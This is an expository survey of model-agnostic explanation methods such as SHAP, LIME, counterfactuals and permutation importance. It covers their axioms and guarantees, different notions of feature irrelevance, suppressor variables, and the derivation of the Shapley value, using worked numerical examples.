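# Axioms, guarantees and diagnostic checks for model-agnostic explanations

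## Black-box explanation methods, axioms and guarantees

A model-agnostic explanation method explains what a machine-learning model does by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. It does not use the model's internals, so the same method works on a decision tree, a neural network, or a commercial system that customers can query but not inspect. Many such methods exist, and two of them can explain the same prediction quite differently. Researchers have tried to address this by proposing axioms, or properties that an explanation must have, and proving theorems about the methods that satisfy them.

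A model here is a function f that takes a list of features (such as an applicant's age or the presence of a word in an email) as input and returns either a number or a class such as "spam". An analyst with black-box access can choose any input and see the output, but can do nothing else. According to Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, black-box explanation methods sample some data, change it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate those predictions.

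Explaining a classifier's predictions can reveal flaws that its accuracy score doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. When they explained one of its predictions, the words that counted were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

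That explanation was local, meaning that it concerned a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves on average across a dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa.

### What the methods return

The model f = 2x₁ + x₂ is an example small enough to check by hand. The data also contain a third feature, x₃, which f ignores. For now, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so the average prediction is 1.5. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where f returns 3. A decision rule converts the model's output to "yes" if f is at least 2 and "no" otherwise.

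- Shapley attributions divide the gap between the prediction and a reference prediction among the features. Here the gap is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the shares are 1 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).
- LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, fits a simple model to f's outputs around the explained input and returns the simple model's weights. If switching a feature off means setting it to 0, the weights are 2, 1 and 0.
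- Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, returns a rule that is enough to settle the prediction with high probability, whatever the other features are. Here the rule is "if x₁ = 1, then yes".
- A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the decision to differ: had x₁ been 0, the answer would have been "no".
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. If the true target happens to equal f exactly, the mean squared error grows by about 2 for x₁, by about 0.5 for x₂ and by 0 for x₃.
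- A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their usual spread. For x₁ it rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

Permutation importance and partial dependence plots are global, and the other four methods are local. Even on a model this simple, x₁ scores 1 by one method and 2 by another, and neither number is a mistake. The Shapley share measures how far x₁ pushes this prediction from the average, while LIME's weight measures what happens when x₁ drops from 1 to 0. (Permutation importance also gives 2, but by coincidence, since its unit is squared error.)

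### Goals, axioms, guarantees and assumptions

Papers on explanation often conflate goals, axioms, guarantees and assumptions. The goal is what the user wants to know. An axiom is a precise property that a method must have. A guarantee is a theorem about what the method's output establishes, and an assumption is a condition on the model or the data without which the theorem fails. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) similarly distinguish the scientific question, the assumptions about data and model, and the method. They warn that a method may be designed to measure one notion of relevance while its output identifies another.

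The small model shows how that can happen. Suppose x₃ records an applicant's sex, and an auditor wants to know whether the program uses it. The relevant axiom is called dummy. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) states that a feature's attribution must be zero if changing that feature while holding the others fixed never changes f's output.

Whether Shapley attributions satisfy this depends on how they treat missing features. Computing them requires the output of f when only some features are present, but most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the absent values must be filled in. The interventional approach draws these values from the data without regard to the features that are present. The conditional approach averages over the values that the absent features take in the data when the present features have their given values.

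Now change the data and leave f alone. Let x₃ be a perfect copy of x₁, so that the two are always equal. The attributions for the input (1, 1, 1) become:

| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ (unused) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the right-hand column, a feature that the program doesn't use gets as much credit as one that it does. This is because learning that x₃ = 1 also tells us that x₁ = 1, which raises the expected prediction from 1.5 to 2.5. Learning x₁ directly raises it by the same amount, so the two features split the credit. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the same effect in a smaller case, f = x₁ with an unused copy x₂.

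The interventional choice guarantees that an unused feature gets exactly zero, for every model and every distribution of the data. If f ignores x₃, its output is the same whether x₃ keeps its value or gets a random one, so adding x₃ to any set of present features contributes nothing. The conditional choice needs an assumption to give the same guarantee, such as independence of the features. The two choices coincide under independence, but a feature that perfectly copies another is completely dependent on it.

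Shapley values always satisfy the dummy axiom, and in a sense this includes the values in the right-hand column. As Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi explain, the axiom applies to the function that assigns a value to each set of present features. Under the conditional choice, that function depends on whether x₃ is present, even though f does not depend on x₃. So a paper can correctly report that its method satisfies the dummy axiom even when the method assigns 0.5 to a feature that the program never uses.

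The conditional numbers are still useful to someone who wants to know which recorded facts help to guess the model's output. That person should count x₃, because in these data it is as informative as x₁. For the auditor's question, the interventional choice is clearly better.

Even when a method guarantees that an unused feature gets zero attribution, a zero does not prove that the feature is unused. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature at its average value therefore gets zero, however large its weight.

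### Why use axioms at all

Researchers routinely judge predictions by comparing them with the correct answers in a test set, but test sets don't usually include correct explanations. Honegger's (2018) master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed axioms for comparing explanation methods because classifiers had many standard performance measures while explanations had none.

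Part of the trouble is that an explanation can be "correct" in two senses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the truth about the process that generated the data from the truth about the model's behaviour. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a medical case from earlier work in which the two differ. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. This was accurate in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is therefore a correct explanation of the model, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma itself makes pneumonia less deadly. Most evaluations of explanation methods, like the axioms discussed so far, concern the truth about the model.

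Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered data from those caused by the model or the explanation method. One common test for image classifiers alters the pixels with the highest attributions and checks that the model's score falls, but the score could fall just because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another checks whether the attributions lie inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but the model may well be using the background, such as the leaf on which a butterfly sits.

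Axioms avoid this problem by relying on cases where the correct answer is clear. Nobody knows the correct attribution for every pixel of a photograph, but everyone can agree that a pixel the network ignores should get zero. A proof that a method satisfies an axiom applies to every model, so no benchmark is needed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add that axioms help locate disagreements between methods. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that it is usually unproductive to ask which explanation is right, but possible to determine which axioms each method satisfies.

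A drawback of this approach is that a few harmless-looking axioms can together determine more than anyone intended. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the standard axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. They start with models so simple that the attribution seems obvious and build the rest from those. This method still depends on someone's judgment of what the obvious attribution is in the simple cases.

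### From Shapley to SHAP

The oldest of these ideas, the Shapley value, comes from economics. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, and according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it became a central concept in cooperative game theory. It rests on axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. By 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and Lemaire and colleagues, had each developed a general method for explaining any classifier's individual predictions, but both methods hid only one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, showed how this fails on the expression "1 OR 1". If either input is hidden, the result is still 1, so both inputs look irrelevant. Their own method hides every subset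 of the features and takes the Shapley value. With both inputs hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, and the two inputs split the remaining 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates the use of Shapley values for single predictions to this paper, although Štrumbelj and colleagues had published a version in 2009 that retrained the classifier for each subset. LIME, published in 2016, did not use game theory. Lundberg and Lee published *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* later that year and the full SHAP paper in 2017. The SHAP paper showed that LIME and five other methods all return a sum with one term per feature, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties that Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. They defined SHAP with the conditional choice but, to make it computable,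 approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to the interventional choice. Much of the later argument about the two columns in the table above stems from that approximation.

### Lipton's objection

A year before SHAP, Lipton complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically, absent further explanation". Lipton used "axiomatically" in its everyday sense, to criticize authors who treat it as self-evident that their model or method is interpretable, without saying what they mean by that or why anyone should want it. Lipton found that people gave various reasons for wanting interpretability, including trust, causal insight and fairness, and that a method could serve one without serving another. Lipton therefore recommended that authors offering after-the-fact explanations set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

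Mathematical axioms meet half of this demand. They specify what a method does, but a separate argument is needed to show what it is good for. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness, the axiom that attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction, by pointing to models whose numeric score matters, such as one that sets insurance premiums. They see less need for completeness when the score is only used to pick the top label. Other axioms get less justification. For symmetry, which requires equal attributions for interchangeable features, Sundararajan and Najmi say only that it is "a natural requirement with obvious justification", which is very close to what Lipton was complaining about.

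## Stating the question: what would make a feature irrelevant

The auditor in the previous section asked whether the program uses an applicant's sex, which is a precise question. Most questions about models start out vaguer, often as "is this feature important?" Raskutti and colleagues make such questions precise by first stating what would have to be true for the feature to be irrelevant. They call that statement a null importance, after the null hypothesis in statistics, which states what it means for an effect to be absent.

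### Five kinds of irrelevance

Xⱼ denotes the feature in question, X₋ⱼ all the other features, and Y the target (the outcome the model predicts). Raskutti and colleagues define five main notions.

- Functional: the model's output never depends on the feature. Some function g of the other features gives f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x.
- Marginal statistical: the feature is independent of the target, I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another and is zero exactly when they are independent.
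- Conditional statistical: the feature tells us nothing about the target once we know all the other features, I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0.
- Risk-based: dropping the feature costs no accuracy, R*₋ⱼ = R*. R* is the lowest expected error that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest without feature j.
- Causal: setting the feature to a different value does not change the target's distribution, P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = b)) for all a and b. The "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value instead of just observing it.

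Only functional irrelevance concerns the model f itself. The other four concern the data, the best models that one could train, or the world.

Functional irrelevance also has weaker versions that apply to a single input. A feature is locally irrelevant at x if small changes to its value at x do not change the output. If a program approves anyone who earns more than 30,000, income is locally irrelevant for an applicant who earns 50,000, even though the decision depends on nothing else. The pointwise version is weaker still and requires only that the derivative of f with respect to the feature be zero at x. The function x² meets this condition at x = 0, although it rises on both sides.

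### A feature that only cancels noise

The same feature can be relevant under one notion and irrelevant under another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction without being related to the disease.

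The simplest mathematical case has two features, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where the target y and the noise d are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model f = x₁ − x₂ then predicts y exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction and points out that the weights, 1 and −1, make the two features look equally important.

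If y = 1 and d = 2, then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and f = 1. The interventional Shapley attributions (again weight times distance from the mean) are 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, which sum to 1, as completeness requires. But x₂ is unrelated to y, so it is wrong to read the −2 as "a high x₂ is evidence of a low y".

The conditional choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Knowing only that x₁ = 3 raises the expected output from 0 to 1.5, because on average half of x₁ is noise. Knowing only x₂ leaves the expected output at 0. So x₂ contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 if it comes second, and its attribution is the average, −0.25. The remaining 1.25 goes to x₁.

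| Notion | Is x₂ irrelevant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | No | f falls by 1 whenever x₂ alone rises by 1 |
| Marginal statistical | Yes | x₂ is independent of y |
| Conditional statistical | No | Given x₁, learning x₂ reveals y exactly |
| Risk-based (squared error) | No | Without x₂, the lowest possible error rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Causal | Yes | Changing x₂ does not change y |

The causal notion also makes x₁ irrelevant, because x₁ is an effect of y and not a cause. Someone looking for a way to change y should ignore both features, even though together they predict y perfectly.

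### When the notions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these notions coincide under suitable conditions, and they give counterexamples for when the conditions fail.

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if Y equals f(X) with no noise, f varies smoothly enough with the feature, and the feature still varies over a continuous range once the others are known. The last condition rules out duplicates. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, each feature is conditionally irrelevant because the other determines Y, yet f uses both. Real data often come close to this. In one cancer dataset with 300 molecular features, the typical feature had a correlation of about 0.72 with its closest match.

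For risk-based and conditional irrelevance to coincide, the class of models must include the true distribution of Y given the features, and only that distribution must minimize the error measure. Suppose that x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, and that x₂ and Y both equal x₁². Then x₂ adds no information to x₁. But a linear model cannot square x₁, so without x₂ its best prediction is always the average of Y, 1/3, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 4/45. The feature x₂ therefore counts as risk-relevant. An unsuitable error measure can instead make an informative feature count as risk-irrelevant. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of Y given the features, so a feature that affects the spread of Y but not its average counts as risk-irrelevant, although it carries information about Y.

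Marginal and conditional irrelevance are easier to confuse. If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but not the other way round. For example, if we flip two fair coins and set Y to 1 when exactly one lands heads (the logical operation XOR), each coin alone is independent of Y, but the two together determine it. When features are dependent, conditional irrelevance can fail to imply marginal irrelevance, since a copy of a useful feature is conditionally irrelevant but still associated with the target.

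Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if the feature's values were assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Without randomization, a feature can be a noisy reading of a hidden cause of Y. It is then associated with Y, but changing the reading does not change Y. A cause of Y can also be conditionally irrelevant. If X affects Y only through M, changing X changes Y, but X adds no information about Y once M is known. An analyst who includes M among the features could therefore dismiss X even though it is a cause.

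### Must an important feature be associated with the target?

Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of feature attribution assume that important features are linked to the target. Their statistical association property requires any feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the target, so a marginally irrelevant feature must get zero attribution. They consider this property necessary, though not sufficient, for three common purposes: finding faults in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to intervene on. For example, a doctor may reject a good model because it gave weight to age, which is unrelated to the disease.

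Many popular methods lack the property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what different methods return on a two-class problem with two features, one informative and one a suppressor, whose noise is correlated. The classifier being explained is the best possible one, so poor training cannot account for the results. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME, counterfactual explanations and both kinds of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the correlation is nonzero.

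The example f = x₁ − x₂ shows how. Shuffling x₂ brings back the noise that x₂ had cancelled and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. The partial dependence plot for x₂ is a falling line, −x₂. If the decision depends on whether f is positive, the nearest counterfactual to the input (3, 2) lies at the boundary point (2.5, 2.5), so it changes x₂ as much as x₁. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help, because a suppressor can rank first. If x₁ were y + 3d, the exact model would be x₁ − 3x₂, and x₂ would have three times the weight of x₁ despite being unrelated to y.

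A few methods did give the suppressor a score of zero. One was the M-plot, which shows the model's average output among cases that share a given value of the feature. In the example, that average is 0 for every value of x₂ because x₁ shifts with x₂ in the data and the model subtracts the shift. Another was Pattern, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, also 0 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they take the correlations in the data into account.

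Although one counterexample proves that a method lacks the property, a method that passes on one linear problem may still fail on others. Wilming and colleagues left nonlinear models with interacting features to future work.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) reports that even linear models, and additive models that sum a curve for each feature, lead readers to credit suppressors. Anyone can read the weights of x₁ − x₂ directly, but they are as easy to misinterpret as a SHAP value.

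Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the problem to collider bias, a well-known effect in causal inference. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. The reading is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. C averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25. A reading of 125 on its own implies a chance of diabetes of about 7%. If the patient ate nothing, the chance is above 99%, and if C was 100, it is practically zero, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Shapley values computed from these probabilities therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the glucose reading, but it does not mean that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

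The proposed remedy is to treat the other features as set by intervention instead of observed. If someone had artificially fixed G at 125, neither the reading nor breakfast would be evidence about diabetes, so C gets zero. To do this, an analyst must know which variables cause which, and generally can't learn that from the data alone.

Martin and Haufe reject the simpler remedy of checking each feature's association with the target separately, because features can jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. In the two-coin example, the output for one head and one tail is 1 against an average of 0.5, and Shapley values give each coin 0.25. This seems right, but neither coin is associated with Y by itself, so these values violate the statistical association property. An M-plot, by contrast, is flat for both coins and misses the pattern. This is a problem for the claim that scientific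 discovery requires the property, since Haufe and colleagues give a disease caused by a complex interaction of genes as an example of what explanations might help to discover.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

The standard reply to the suppressor argument is that an explanation of a model should report every feature the model uses. By that standard, the attribution of −2 to x₂ is correct. If the sensor for x₂ were stuck at its average of 0, the output would rise from 1 to 3, so the real reading lowered the output by 2. Sarpong and Commey call an attribution faithful if it describes the model's own behaviour, regardless of how a person would judge the same case. An attribution of zero for x₂ would omit its effect on the output.

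Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is right in general, and they give an example of each. For the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected, because for a linear model the interventional attribution is the change from setting a feature to its average.

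The second example uses gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. The fitted model was a sparse linear one, which tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave importance to genes that the model left out but that were correlated with those it used. A biologist choosing genes to test would prefer that ranking, since the particular model is of no interest.

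Suppressors complicate this division. Chen and colleagues call conditional Shapley values true to the data, yet these values still give x₂ an attribution of −0.25. They describe how each feature changes the expected output given the features already known. This is a fact about the data, but most people who ask whether x₂ is related to y have a different fact in mind.

The distinction matters in a fairness audit. Suppose x₁ is a test score, y is the ability an employer wants to predict, and d is an unfair advantage that one group has on the test. If x₂ records the group, f = x₁ − x₂ removes the advantage. Its output is independent of group, so it satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion that Raskutti and colleagues classify as marginal irrelevance with the model's output in place of the target. But the model uses x₂, so it violates a rule that forbids any use of group membership.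 If the employer deletes x₂ to comply, the best remaining prediction is x₁/2, which depends on group because the test score does.

Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that a nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits sex, or that it uses sex to remove the influence of sex. *Feature salience* (2026) applies the argument to image classifiers that use a watermark only to suppress irrelevant variation. "Correcting" such a classifier could needlessly reduce its accuracy, and attributions alone cannot distinguish it from one that uses the watermark as a shortcut.

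So the two sides disagree more about what people may conclude from the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses. They object that people then draw conclusions about diseases or job candidates from the same list. The statistical association property is too strict as a requirement for all attributions, but much more reasonable as a check on claims about the target, with an exception for interactions.

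In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the controversy to researchers who conflate the goals of model audit and scientific inference. In an audit, the analyst distrusts the model, compares it with known facts or legal standards, and may try inputs that would never occur in reality. In scientific inference, the analyst trusts the model enough to learn from it, and unrealistic inputs become a problem. They recommend several rounds of auditing before drawing scientific conclusions from a model.

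### From a question to an estimate

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a five-step procedure for scientific inference. They illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Laura, and real data on students in Portuguese schools. Laura wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. A linear model that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade alone has a mean squared error of 16.0 on unseen students. A neural network that uses all the features has an error of 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the relationship she is interested in.

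The first step is to write the question as a formula. Laura asks for the expected mathematics grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ, so her target is Q = E[Y ∣ Xₚ].

The second step is to check whether the question can be answered from a model at all. Let m be the optimal model, the one with the lowest possible expected error. The question is identifiable if Q can be computed from m and some stated knowledge about how the data are distributed. If even m isn't enough to answer the question, a real model won't be either.

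The meaning of m depends on the error measure. With squared error, m gives the average of Y for each combination of features, m(x) = E[Y ∣ X = x]. Laura's network was trained this way, so she can average m over the other features as they occur among students with a given Portuguese grade to get Q = E[m(X) ∣ Xₚ]. To do this, she also needs to know the distribution of those other features given Xₚ. If she had trained with absolute error, m would give medians, which in general don't determine the average. A classifier trained only to maximize the number of correct answers has a similar limitation, because its optimal version gives the most likely class and not the probabilities.

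Suppose Laura instead asks whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. This question fails the test because m describes associations among students as they are, and tutoring would change those students. She would need an experiment or causal assumptions. For example, if the measured features account for everything that influences both grades, and include nothing that the Portuguese grade affects, then a standard method, the partial dependence plot, shows the causal effect when applied to an optimal model.

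In step three, Laura applies the same calculation to her actual model f and gets E[f(X) ∣ Xₚ], which is the M-plot again. Freiesleben and colleagues require the calculation to be continuous, so that a nearly optimal model gives a nearly correct answer.

In step four, Laura estimates the result from finite data. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over the students who have it. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points either way. Her reason is that she believes grades are noisy, since students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. Someone with a different view of grading would get a somewhat different curve.

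Step five measures the uncertainty, which has two sources. Model error is the difference between the answer from the optimal model and the answer from f. Estimation error arises because Laura computes the answer from f on a limited sample. Her confidence intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20) and wide outside that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error. The intervals that include model error rely on the assumption that the training procedure would find the optimal model on average over many training sets, and she cannot test this assumption.

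An audit examines f itself, so f doesn't need to approximate an optimal model. This removes model error and leaves only estimation error.

The table below matches common questions to formal targets, drawing on the definitions of Raskutti and colleagues and of Freiesleben and colleagues. A later section covers which dataset-wide importance measures identify which kind of irrelevance.

| User's question | Formal target | Needed besides the model's outputs |
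|---|---|---|
| Does the program use this feature at all? | Whether f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x | Nothing, though a finite number of queries cannot prove that it never does |
| Are the program's outputs related to this feature? | Whether I(Xⱼ; f(X)) = 0 | A representative sample of inputs |
| Is this feature, by itself, related to the outcome? | Whether I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 | Data on the feature and the outcome |
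| Does it add information to the other features? | Whether I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0 | Data on all features and the outcome |
| Could we stop collecting it without losing accuracy? | Whether R*₋ⱼ = R* | Outcome data, a class of models and an error measure |
| What outcome should we expect if we know only this feature? | E[Y ∣ Xⱼ] | An accurate model trained with squared error, and the distribution of the other features given this one |
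| Would changing it in the world change the outcome? | Whether P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = a)) is the same for every a | An experiment or causal assumptions |
| What is its share in this prediction? | The Shapley value for a chosen value function v(S) | A reference, a rule for absent features, and a reason to accept the Shapley axioms |

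## Choosing axioms for dividing a prediction among features

The Shapley value gives a feature's share of a prediction only if we accept its axioms. The model f = 2x₁ + 6x₁x₂x₃ shows what accepting them involves. It returns 8 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0, 0). Of those 8 units, 2 clearly belong to x₁. The other 6 appear only when all three features are 1, so it is much less clear how to divide them.

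In game-theoretic terms, the features are players and any set of them is a coalition. Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their explained values and the rest have their reference values, minus the output at the reference. So v is 0 for every coalition without x₁, 8 for all three features together, and 2 for every other coalition that includes x₁. The next section covers other ways to handle absent features.

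Writing φᵢ for the attribution of feature i and N for the set of all n features, the four Shapley axioms are:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: for any games v and w and any numbers a and b, φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w).

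The axioms' names vary between papers. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call the third axiom "null" and use "dummy" for the stronger requirement that a feature which adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i.

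The bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. The formula therefore averages how much feature i changes the output when it is switched on, over all orders of switching on the features. In two of the six orders x₁ comes last and adds 8, and in the other four it adds 2, so its average is 4. x₂ and x₃ each add 6 when they come last and nothing otherwise, so each averages 2. The attributions (4, 2, 2) sum to 8.

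### Why no other rule works

The proof starts with unanimity games. For any nonempty set T of features, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 if all features in T are present and 0 otherwise.

1. The axioms leave no choice in a unanimity game. A feature outside T never changes the value, so dummy gives it 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal attributions. By completeness these sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|.
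2. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with exactly one possible set of weights. To find them, start with the smallest coalitions and set c_T to v(T) minus the weights of all smaller sets inside T. In the example, {x₁} gets weight 2, every other single feature and every pair gets 0, and the full set gets 8 − 2 = 6. Hence v = 2u₁ + 6u₁₂₃, which has the same form as the model.
3. Linearity now determines the answer for every game: φᵢ is the sum of c_T/|T| over all sets T that contain i. This gives x₁ 2/1 + 6/3 = 4 and each of the others 6/3 = 2.

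So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the Shapley formula does. In any order, the successive changes add up to v(N), and a feature that never changes the value adds 0. Averaging over all orders treats interchangeable features alike, and averages are linear. On a unanimity game, a member of T adds 1 exactly when it is the last member of T to arrive, which happens in 1/|T| of the orders, as step 1 requires.

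Step 1 is easy to accept, since few people would object to splitting a purely joint effect equally. Linearity, which extends that judgment to every other game, is harder to justify.

### What each axiom is for

We can see what an axiom contributes by dropping it and finding a rule that satisfies the other three. The table does this for the same model with a fourth feature that f ignores.

| Axiom dropped | Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ (unused) |
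|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Completeness | Banzhaf value | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Symmetry | Changes in the fixed order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Dummy | Equal shares for all | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linearity | Egalitarian least core | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |

The dummy axiom matters most to an auditor, who doesn't want an unused feature to get credit. Gevaert and Saeys illustrate the stronger version with a three-player game in which player 1 adds exactly 1 to every coalition. A naive rule gives each player the average worth of the coalitions that include them, so player 1 gets 4.25. If player 2 then adds 3 more to every coalition, player 1's attribution rises to 5.75, although player 1 still adds only 1. Player 1's Shapley value would be 1 in both cases.

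The protection that the dummy axiom gives depends on v. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes one common v, which measures a feature set's predictive power. With this v, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the target and of all other features, which is of little help to someone selecting features.

Symmetry stops the result from depending on the order in which someone listed the features. In the fixed order above, x₃ gets all 6 units of the joint effect only because it comes last. A fixed order might still be useful if the features have a natural sequence. For example, a hospital that already has a patient's age and blood pressure may want to know how much an expensive scan added to the prediction, and the fixed order gives this amount directly. Gevaert and Saeys cite a theorem that describes the alternatives. Among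 rules that average a feature's marginal contributions, the complete ones are exactly those that take a weighted average over orders, with any choice of weights.

Linearity is useful when a model is a sum or an average. With it, the attributions for a forest of 500 decision trees are the average of the attributions for the single trees. The egalitarian least core is not linear. It selects the most equal shares among those that leave no coalition with much less than it could produce alone. For 2x₁ it gives (2, 0, 0), and for 6x₁x₂x₃ it gives (2, 2, 2). But for their sum it gives 2.67 to each feature, so the attributions don't show the extra effect of x₁.

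Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, nevertheless argue against linearity. They score a ranking of players by adding the players one at a time, highest-ranked first, and summing the game's values after each step. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gets the highest possible score. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking scores −30, the lowest of all 24 possible orders, while the best order scores 0.

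They found this example by random search, so it proves that the problem can occur but not that it is common in real models. Li and colleagues also object that many different games have the same Shapley values. The additive model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, for example, also gets (4, 2, 2). Linearity is only part of the reason for this loss, because any rule that condenses seven coalition values into three numbers must discard some information.

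### Giving up completeness

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where it is the probability that a voter can swing the result. It gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], again summed over all coalitions S without i.

In the three-feature example, x₁ adds 2, 2, 2 and 8 to the four coalitions of the other features, for an average of 3.5. The features x₂ and x₃ each add 6 to one coalition and nothing to the other three, so they each get 1.5. The three values sum to 6.5, which leaves 1.5 units of the prediction unassigned.

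The missing units come from the joint effect, which the Banzhaf value may not distribute in full. In a unanimity game on a set T, where the output is 1 only if every feature in T is present, each member gets 1/2^(|T|−1). Two features therefore receive the whole effect between them, but three receive 3/4 of it, and ten receive only about 2%. The total can also be too large. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of three features are present, each feature gets 0.5 and the sum is 1.5 instead of 1.

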